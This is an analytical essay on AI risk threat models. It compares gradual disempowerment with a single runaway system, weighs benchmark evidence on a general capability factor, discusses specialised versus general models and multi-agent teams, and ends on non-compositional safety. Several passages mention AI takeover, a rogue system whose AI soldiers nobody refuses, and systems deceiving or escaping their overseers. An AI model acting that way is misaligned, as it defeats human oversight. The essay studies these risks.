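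The slow and fast theories may also be more closely connected than *Gradual Disempowerment* implies. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked for more concrete examples, one of the paper's authors agreed that the connection with AI takeover needed more explanation. The author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it might make a takeover more likely. For example, if an army has already replaced its soldiers with AI, nobody is left to refuse a rogue system's orders.

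### What the figures can't yet settle

Most respondents to McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026* said their organisation used AI regularly, so by that measure AI has spread widely. But a company that uses AI to answer customers' emails counts the same as one that couldn't run for a day without it. The survey doesn't show how much organisations depend on AI, or how much less they need their staff.

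The employment figures look more reassuring. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's finding that American unemployment was below 5%, economic growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect this of a normal technology. But national totals can hide a lot, because firms can shrink a department by not hiring, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

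Rising wages are also compatible with gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages climb as automation advances, then collapse shortly before it is complete, probably because people who do the last tasks machines can't do are very valuable until machines can do those too. Workers' share of national income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, might be a better indicator than wages. A lasting fall in that share while the economy grew would fit the theory, though it could have other causes.

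Evidence about who makes decisions is the hardest to find. OpenAI reports that its staff still set research priorities, and several early adopters of AI agents have limited them to small jobs. But people with formal authority over a system may not use it. The operators of the missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003 had the authority to override it but did not. Kulveit and colleagues would like to track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money these systems spend unsupervised, which unemployment and growth figures don't measure.

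Even with better measures, two years of data would do little to show which view is right, because both are consistent with little change over that period. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. In the calculation that ends with automated firms producing three-quarters of all output, their share rises from 10% to about 11% in the first two years.

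## Is intelligence one quantity?

It may take decades for figures on jobs and growth to support one of these views over another, but researchers have already given hundreds of AI models the same tests. The scores are relevant to an older disagreement about whether intelligence is a single quantity or a set of skills that can improve separately.

The case for fearing one runaway system depends on its skills improving together. A system that gets better at AI research would also have to get better at finding security holes, planning over years and guessing what its overseers suspect. Developers, or the system itself, would also need to be able to raise these skills together. If each skill required separate data and years of separate work, developers could improve the useful ones without improving the dangerous ones.

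The argument for putting more weight on specialised systems depends on AI systems' abilities being uneven in ways that affect how dangerous they are. For example, if a system can design a drug, being unable to count the letters in a word doesn't make it any safer, but being unable to deceive the scientists checking its work would.

### Arguments for many kinds of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He objects to graphs that show intelligence as a line running from small animals up to geniuses and beyond, because nobody can put a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla in order along it. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but that doesn't place squirrels above people on that line.

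Kelly expects each AI system to be strong in some kinds of thinking and weak in others, because engineers always face trade-offs. Some machines can outrun or outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly argues that specialists will likewise outperform a mind built to do everything.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that "smarter" still has a meaning. It uses baseball as an example. Running, throwing and hitting are separate skills, but every professional centre fielder is better than the paper's author at all three, so nobody has to combine them into one scale to see who is the better player.

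Which of two AI systems ranks higher overall can depend on how much each skill counts. Suppose system A scores 9 for programming and 8 for negotiation, system B scores 4 and 5, and system C scores 10 and 2. A ranks above B however the skills are weighted. But A averages 8.5 to C's 6 if the skills count equally, and 8.9 to C's 9.2 if programming counts for 90%.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single score for general intelligence depends on arbitrary weights of this kind. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, uses one of many possible sets of weights. This is a good objection to ranking A against C, but it doesn't affect A and B. A system that was better than people at everything would be dangerous in much the same way whether or not its intelligence was one quantity.

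The chance that a system beats people at every skill depends on how closely the skills move together. Suppose a future system has a 90% chance of beating people at each of 18 skills. If those chances are independent, its chance of beating people at all 18 is about 15%. If the skills rise and fall together, it could be close to 90%.

The AI researcher François Chollet questions whether test scores measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, but one learned from 50 games and the other from 50 million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. Developers can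 make a system more skilled by giving it more training data, so high scores on many tests may only show that it was trained extensively for many tasks.

Chollet says other definitions may be valid too. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that such a test may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Most available data come from ordinary benchmarks, which measure what Chollet calls skill.

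### How statisticians look for a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904, after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

A correlation measures how closely two tests agree. It is 1 if they agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Epoch AI compared 17 AI benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of models. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation will put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time.

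Principal component analysis combines many such comparisons. A statistician first rescales each test's scores so that their average is 0 and their variance, a measure of how widely they spread, is 1. Seventeen tests then have a total variance of 17. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would raise the variance. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

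If every pair of tests had a correlation of exactly 0.73, the best weights would be equal. The first component's variance would be 1 plus 0.73 for each of the other 16 tests, and its share of the total would be

$$\frac{1 + 16 \times 0.73}{17} \approx 0.75$$

The other 16 components would each account for about 1.6% of the variance. If the tests were unrelated, every component would account for about 6%. The real correlations vary from pair to pair, so 75% is an approximation, but it shows how moderately strong correlations between pairs of tests produce one dominant component across the whole set.

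Factor analysis is a related method that starts with an assumption about where the scores come from. In its simplest form, each rescaled score $x$ is

$$x = \lambda f + e$$

where $f$ is a hidden factor that affects every test, $\lambda$ is the test's loading, or how strongly the factor affects it, and $e$ is whatever is peculiar to that test. Two tests with loadings of 0.85 will have a correlation of about $0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.72$. Researchers who use this method often report a factor's share of the common variance, which leaves out $e$, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with a component's share of the total.

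Either method finds a largest dimension even in random numbers. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis, which keeps only the dimensions that are larger than those in random data of the same shape.

### What the studies found

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

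Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also used data from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so the two studies don't provide fully independent evidence. Zhu had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a model run at a particular setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Zhu tested whether these four formed a separate factor and found that, by a rule set in advance, they did not.

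A test based on prediction gave a different result. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For the four work-related benchmarks, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, though probably not quite all.

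Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests what a single measure of capability misses. Its tests included vision and computer use, and the first principal component explained only about half the variance in scores. A second component, whose significance was borderline under parallel analysis, separated out models that were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

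Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind found something similar when they used 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability number (Ho, Denain and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). Several Claude models did better on a programming test than expected from their number, and worse on a test that involved images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers accept that one number can't fully describe a model, and used one for simplicity.

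Some abilities fit a general factor less well. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, though ten models are too few for a firm conclusion. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models for creativity in six domains and found that a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, so models may have a broad creative ability that is partly separate from reasoning.

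The number of factors also depends on the tests and the rule for counting them. Zhu cites an earlier study that found three factors among 29 language models and another that found eight among 60.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor is weakening. The first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released over the next six months. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers starting to specialise, after a period of taking the same approach of building larger models and using more data. The figure fell to 64% for later models, but this comes from only four models and four benchmarks, too few to confirm a second factor. The samples are so small that one or two unusual models could have produced the decline. Zhu's larger sample from July 2026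 still had a dominant first component, though it covered different tests and a wider range of release dates.

Krakauer also subtracted the general component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. Much of this effect comes from the subtraction itself, so it is weak evidence that models gain some skills at the expense of others. A model that scores above its own overall level on one test must score below it on others. With five tests weighted about equally, the remaining correlations must average roughly −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pattern among the tests is more informative. Competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic grouped with programming.

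### Why a general factor doesn't prove a general ability

Among children aged 4 to 14, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Release date can create similar correlations between AI test scores. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores from a sample that spans several years will be highly correlated even if progress on one skill does nothing for another. This may be one reason why the first component is so much larger for AI models than for people, for whom Krakauer gives a typical range of 40% to 60%.

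Krakauer's data show how large the effect could be. Release date accounts for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic scores and 72% in graduate-level science scores. Even if nothing else connected these two tests, they would have a correlation of

$$\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72} \approx 0.58$$

The benchmarks do seem to share more than a trend over time, because the first component's share of the variance across all five fell only from 90% to 77% when Krakauer removed that trend. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, with a 95% interval for the drop of −5 to 33 percentage points. Neither adjusted figure measures the general factor's true strength, because removing the trend also removes real progress that may have a common cause. Adjusting for model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity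 in large language model evaluations*, found that this adjustment reduced the average correlation among 19 reasoning tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Test scores can also correlate because the tests use some of the same skills. Almost every benchmark requires a model to read a question, follow instructions and keep track of several facts. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that this overlap alone could produce a general factor. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 73 of them. Two tests will share about 53 skills, so their correlation will be about $53/73 \approx 0.73$. That matches the median correlation Epoch AI found, even though the example includes no general ability.

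Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models with many skills.

Epoch AI counts the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming by agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on training data for particular industries also supports the contingent world, although that training might improve other skills too. But early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs at many language tasks, which fits the deep world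 better. Their success also counts against Kelly's claim that a generalist must lose to specialists.

The ADeLe scales avoid some of these statistical problems by measuring abilities separately. Their developers chose 18 dimensions, including attention, spatial reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and used a language model to rate how much of each was demanded by about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model that scores 4 for spatial reasoning should correctly answer about half the questions that demand level 4 spatial reasoning and no higher level of any other ability. Among the 21 models with published profiles, newer ones have improved across the whole range of abilities. Larger models mainly gain knowledge, while models that reason step by step before answering gain more in logic, abstraction and understanding other minds, so abilities can rise in the same years for partly different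 reasons.

An experiment would be better evidence than these comparisons. Researchers could train copies of one model on a single skill, such as chip design, and measure what happens to unrelated skills, such as persuasion. Large gains in persuasion would support the view that intelligence is one quantity. A correlation between the two skills across models from different years and companies doesn't show whether they share an underlying ability or were improved separately.

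### A ranking without units

Even a perfect general factor would only show which models are more capable, not by how much. Lewis's objection that AI capability has no equivalent of degrees Celsius applies here too. Ho and colleagues calculate a model's capability from the formula

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If $\alpha = 1$, models that are 0, 1, 2 and 3 units above the difficulty of a benchmark will score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The formula treats the steps between those scores as equal gains in capability. That is an assumption, and a different S-shaped curve could keep the models in the same order while changing the distances between them.

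Whether progress looks explosive can depend on the units, as in the toy model of an intelligence explosion. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year. They also found that capability predicts METR's time horizons fairly well if each extra unit multiplies the horizon by $e^{3.69}$, or about 40. Linear progress on their scale then corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, which becomes about 7.6 times as long each year.

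The scale used for scores can even affect how many factors there seem to be. Kearns found one dominant factor in ordinary percentage scores, with 72% of the common variance. An alternative analysis, which stretched out the differences near 0% and 100% and included model size, produced two large factors, with 41% and 36%. Kearns attributes this result to how the analysis handles size, but a version with the stretched scores and no size term gave almost the same split, so the change of scale was probably responsible. When Zhu stretched scores in a similar way, the first factor's share instead rose from 74.5% to 91.8%.

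### What each threat model can claim

Someone who worries about a single powerful system can reasonably claim that general-purpose models' skills tend to improve together. A developer whose new model is much better at programming should expect it to be better at many other things too. The test scores don't show that one improvement causes all the others, or that general capability is growing explosively.

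That argument could still hold in the contingent world. An AI system good at research could work on persuasion, hacking and planning one after another, as human developers do now. This would take longer than improving one underlying ability, and people would have more chances to notice which skills the system was working on. But it could still end with a system better than people at everything.

The general factor also weakens any safety argument that relies on giving copies of a general-purpose model narrow roles, because a model that is good enough at accounting to check invoices is probably good at much else. This reasoning does not extend to systems specialised by training, because the studies compared only language models. A chess program or a credit model would score close to zero on most of the tests, and adding many such programs to the sample could weaken the general factor considerably.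 Its strength among language models is therefore no evidence that a credit model has abilities outside its task.

A strong general factor also doesn't mean that rival models make the same mistakes. Two models can each answer 80% of questions correctly without missing any of the same questions. To tell whether models would fail together, researchers need their individual answers, but these studies use only each model's total score on each test.

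People who stress separate skills can argue that an overall score is a poor substitute for testing a particular danger. When Zhu predicted the work-related benchmarks from the average of the others, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in seven models will do at least half a standard deviation better than predicted. The errors could be larger for a skill unlike anything on the usual benchmarks. None of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's study was designed to measure how well a model can deceive its overseers, so a developer would have to test for that directly.

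## Will specialised systems last beside general models?

Even a model that does well on nearly every test may be the wrong choice for a job that a cheaper system does almost as well. Buyers' choices affect how AI could go wrong. If they choose general models for everything, most AI systems will be copies of a few models, each with far more abilities than its job requires. If they choose specialised systems, most will lack the abilities needed to escape anyone's control, and more of the danger will come from how they interact.

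### One model for many jobs

Drexler forecast in 2019 that developers would build separate systems for different kinds of work. Foundation models made that look wasteful, because a developer can train one model on a very wide range of data and then adapt it to many jobs at little extra cost. Large language models are the main example.

Suppose it costs $100 million to train a specialised system from scratch for one job, while a foundation model costs $5 billion to train and $10 million to adapt to each job. Separate systems are cheaper for up to 55 jobs. For 1,000 jobs, they would cost $100 billion, compared with $15 billion for the foundation model and its adaptations.

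Foundation models could also change the pace of automation. If every job needs its own system, companies will automate the most profitable jobs first and reach the others gradually. But once somebody has paid for the foundation model, each further job costs only $10 million, so many jobs could be automated within a few years. Few companies can afford the initial $5 billion. Most AI products would therefore be built on a few models and could share their flaws, although regulators would have fewer developers to watch.

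Specialised systems still have a place in this account because large general models are expensive to run. A company that has adapted one for translation has a reason to shrink it until it can do little else. There is much less reason to shrink a model that serves as an AI chief executive, since that job uses almost all of the model's knowledge.

Four years after his original forecast, Drexler argued that general models make specialisation easier. One model can translate, write software and answer medical questions, and developers can adapt it to each role with further training or instructions. He still expected other kinds of AI to predict protein structures and control robots, with language models interpreting what people want and coordinating the other systems. His prediction that AI will arrive as many services can therefore still hold, though each copy of a general model has all of that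 model's abilities.

### Reasons to specialise

Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to settle for cheap models that are good enough. They think specialised models may still cost slightly less than the leading models, even if the leading models become much cheaper. They expect progress to depend more on routers, programs that send each task to a suitable model, than on any single model that can do everything.

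El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, focus more on security. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many different tasks, however complicated it is inside. A model that accepts long and varied inputs gives attackers more ways to misdirect it, and training on text from all over the web makes malicious data harder to find. A component with one clear task is easier to check. For example, cryptographers have spent decades studying SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nearly all complex modern software relies on it. Engineers can also limit a specialised component to the access it needs, so a fault or break-in does less damage.

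El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's theory that a less productive worker can still help one who is better at everything. Suppose a general model can review 10 contracts or check 100 invoices in an hour, and a weaker program can review one contract or check 50 invoices. In the time the general model takes to check one invoice, it could review a tenth of a contract. The weaker program could review only a fiftieth of a contract in the time it takes to check one, so it should check the invoices and leave the general model free for contracts.

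Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage was about countries, and one country can't be replaced with a copy of another. But if a specialised system and a general model need the same chips, a data centre can replace the specialised system with a second copy of the general model, which is better at both jobs. The specialised system will last only if it does more work for the same money.

The best statistical argument for generality, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss, is Stein's paradox. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of $p$ unrelated quantities, $x_1$ to $x_p$, and the noise has a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. But if $p$ is at least 3, the statistician can reduce the average total squared error by multiplying every measurement by

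$$1 - \frac{p-2}{x_1^2 + \dots + x_p^2}$$

If the measurements are 2, 1 and 2, for example, each estimate is a ninth smaller than its measurement. Learning from all the data together can therefore help even when the subjects are unrelated, which is a reason to train one model on everything. But the guarantee covers only the total error. Any single estimate may get worse, and a buyer with one job to do cares only about that job. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the argument leaves out the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

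### What a mistake costs

Suppose a general model costs $1 a task and fails 5% of the time, while a specialist costs $0.05 and fails 7% of the time. If each failure costs the buyer $F$ dollars, the average cost of a task is $1 + 0.05F$ with the general model and $0.05 + 0.07F$ with the specialist. The two are equal when

$$F = \frac{1 - 0.05}{0.07 - 0.05} = 47.50$$

The specialised system is the better buy unless a failure costs more than $47.50. It would be good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but probably not for checking a contract.

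The buyer could also use both systems. If failures are easy to spot, as when software won't run, the buyer can try the specialist first and pay for the general model only when the specialist fails. This costs an average of $0.12 a task. If the two systems' failures are independent, both will fail on only 0.35% of tasks.

Real prices are much lower than in this example, which helps the more expensive model. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared language models on medical questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 86.8% correctly for about $0.27 per thousand questions. The best model scored 1.5 percentage points higher and cost seven times as much. For every thousand questions, a buyer who chooses the best model pays about $1.62 more and avoids 15 mistakes. The better model is worth its price if a mistake costs more than about 11 cents, as most medical mistakes do.

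The same is true of a system that uses a small model trained for medicine. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the system's cost at $0.0072 a case, compared with $0.0128 for Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital would save $56 over 10,000 cases, and a single extra misdiagnosis could easily cost more than that.

Cheap systems are often general-purpose models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. *AgentFloor* (2026) found that another, gemma4:26b, matched the larger GPT-5 across 30 tasks that required tools. Both succeeded about 60% of the time, but gemma4:26b, run on a desktop computer, cost a fifteenth as much per success. Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to want something cheap and good enough, but those businesses may buy a small general model rather than a specialised one.

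The case for specialists is stronger in narrow, repetitive work, where they can be both better and cheaper. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models, reports that after further training on choosing software tools, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) beat one with 402 billion. It also cites an estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests that three agent frameworks send to large ones. Running a small model would cost between a tenth and a thirtieth as much.

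A specialist's lead may not last, however. Several laboratories trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) instead gave general models a simple loop in which they edit a proof, read the error messages and try again. On 100 algebra problems at or above doctoral-exam level, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 in this loop, while the specialised prover Leanstral 1.5 had solved 34. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger general model, solved 90.

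### Whether a team beats its best member

Even if general models do most of the work, people may divide it among several copies of a model. Moalla and colleagues also compared their single agent with a system that used the same model but gave separate agents different parts of a proof. Their single agent solved 598 of 672 competition problems at an estimated $1.08 each, while the multi-agent system solved 597 over four attempts, at $1.47 each.

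Other results in mathematics favour dividing the work. *LEVER* (2026), which breaks proofs into parts, solved 96.3% of 80 problems, compared with 80% for an agent that kept everything in one conversation, and cost 34% less. Moalla and colleagues found large differences even among simple loops, depending on how efficiently the model could use Lean, so the single-conversation agent may have been a weak baseline. The benefit was smaller in research-level computer science, where *TCSAlgBench* (2026) found that breaking proofs into intermediate claims raised the success rate from 15.1% to 18.3% with the same number of model calls.

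There is a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do well. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that members of a team write after reading $C$. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a theorem called the data processing inequality:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out a crucial fact from the original but can't add information. An ideal agent that reads everything will therefore do at least as well as one that relies on colleagues' summaries. Real models overlook things in long documents, so a team that divides up the reading may do just as well. The inequality also doesn't cover teams whose members start with different information or tools.

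Tran and Kiela tested models on questions that required combining several facts. They gave single agents and teams of agents the same budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Single agents came first, or were statistically tied for first, at every budget except the smallest.

The value of a team varies widely from task to task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and test, with the same tools and similar computing budgets. In financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator raised the average score from 35% to 63%, because members could research different parts of a question at once. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could look up the recipe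 for a wall, lay out the stone and craft it, while a team would assign one member to research the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. In 15 of 16 later cases, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help, though one version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes it as practical guidance and not a universal law. The rule also makes the finance and planning examples harder to interpret. Single agents scored 35% in finance and 57% in planning, so the teams' results could reflect how easily the work divides, how good the single agents already were, or both. If the rule holds, teams will lose their advantage on today's tasks as models improve, but people will presumably give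 better models harder tasks.

Kim and colleagues' rule failed in a test of customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents, using simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Each team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. With the same limit on tokens, the teams scored an average of 28 percentage points below single agents. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, teams without a limit at best matched single agents, and used 5.5 times as many tokens. Poor design caused part of the loss. The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent followed only about a quarter of its orders to change records exactly.

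Those teams were copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of different models often failed to use their members' knowledge, even though a mixed team should gain more because its members know different things. Four models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. Depending on the test, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% lower than their expert, which was a demanding comparison because the study counted whichever model did best on a given question as the expert. But telling the team which model was the expert didn't solve the problem, because the members kept looking for a compromise between the expert's answer and everyone else's. This tendency to compromise also gave some protection against sabotage, so one member trying to mislead the others did little harm.

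One agent may also be able to fill several roles. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that an agent with a library of skills could come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens. This worked until the library contained too many similar skills for the agent to choose between reliably.

### Searching for flaws and building games

Searching a large amount of software for security flaws should suit a team of agents, because they can look in different places without waiting for one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how 45 agents, all using Claude Mythos Preview, searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all had the same instructions and a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were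 real and new.

The team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Agents working independently, each in an assigned part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. This comparison overstates the team's advantage, because about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code that the independent agents had instructions to search. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

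The team's main advantage came from choosing where to look. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a company would benefit from using both methods. The team's members also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, though nobody had assigned them these roles. A similar team using Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws, so the quality of the model still mattered a great deal.

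Anthropic also asked teams of up to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, a task in which one agent's work depends on another's. It told some teams to organise themselves, gave others set roles, such as programmer and play tester, and gave others a chief executive. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for people and had baffling controls.

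The teams differed in how they worked together. Agents proposed changes to the game's shared code, and the team decided which to accept. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that were never accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only with Sonnet 5, the newest model in the trial, did agents work on the same files and still get most changes accepted. Better models may therefore lose less by working in teams. This trial can't show whether they gain anything, because Anthropic doesn't report how one agent would have done alone.

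### Ten thousand copies of one model

The Navier–Stokes proof does not settle the matter in favour of large teams, because its roughly 10,000 agents were copies of the same internal model in different roles. Some switched to a further-trained version during the work. OpenAI created the roles mainly with prompts. It told some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

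People also shaped the work. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. The staff later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Scientific American traces the general approach to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who saw that an outside force on the fluid might be enough to produce the breakdown.

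The result is therefore strong evidence for a general model and almost none for specialists, since no agent had separate training in fluid mechanics. It is less clear how much the result supports using a collective, because OpenAI doesn't report what one agent, or thousands of agents that never exchanged messages, would have done with the same 130 billion tokens. The company's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

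A team of agents can be worth having even if it uses tokens no more efficiently than one agent, because it saves time. If 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, one agent running at the same speed would need about 100 years to produce as much text. Much of that text would probably be repetition and dead ends, so one agent might not need to produce all of it, but even a tenth would take it a decade.

### The likely mixture

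General models will probably do most of the varied and difficult work. When a task divides into parts that agents can do separately, people will use many copies of a model in different roles, mostly to save time or cover more ground. A single agent will often be better when each step depends on the last.

Combining different general models seems to offer less. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared leading models on 14 benchmarks and found that none was best on all of them. But the best overall, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6% of the top score on each benchmark, so even a perfect router, which always picks the best model for each benchmark, would gain only 2.4 points. A router that chose the cheapest model within a point of the best would cost only about 5% less than the perfect router. The benefit could be larger for work that these benchmarks don't cover.

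Specially trained models should last where a company must make the same small decision millions of times, or where the data are unlike ordinary text. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) found that vision models trained on data from the place where they would be used could outperform models trained on images from the internet. Each place needs its own model, but a smaller model can run four times as fast, so after enough use the savings exceed the cost of training. Developers of general models also build specialised ones. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, which the company trained to work with proteins.

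This mixture is less diverse than the one Drexler first imagined, because many of the specialists will be adapted versions of the same few general models. It could also become less specialised without anyone planning it. If the price of the general model in the earlier example fell from $1 to $0.20 a task, the specialist would be the better buy only where a failure cost less than $7.50. Many buyers would then switch to the general model, and systems with many abilities would take over jobs that need only one ability.

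## Can AI systems that are each safe be unsafe together?

Developers will mostly test AI systems one at a time, whichever systems buyers choose. Those tests are enough only if safety is a compositional property, meaning one that a group always has when every member has it. Never opening the payroll file is compositional, because if no program in an office opens it, the group doesn't either. Staying within a £1,000 spending limit is not, because a hundred programs that each keep to the limit can together spend £100,000.

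### A forbidden result that needs two abilities

Suppose one of a bank's programs can add names to the list of approved payees, and another can send money to anyone on the list. Neither program alone can send money to a stranger, but the two together can. Banks divide these duties among their staff because an employee who had both could do the same.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this into a theorem. The model contains a set of abilities and some rules, each of which says that a system with certain abilities thereby gains another. Starting from a set of abilities $A$, one applies the rules until they add nothing new. The result is the closure of $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, and $A$ is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The smallest example has two harmless abilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, a forbidden result $f$, and one rule, which is that $u_1$ and $u_2$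 together give $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

The two systems are each safe alone but unsafe together, which completes the proof. Spera accepts that the mathematics isn't new, since security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. The example is still useful because both tests gave the right answer about a single system, so testing each system more thoroughly would not help.

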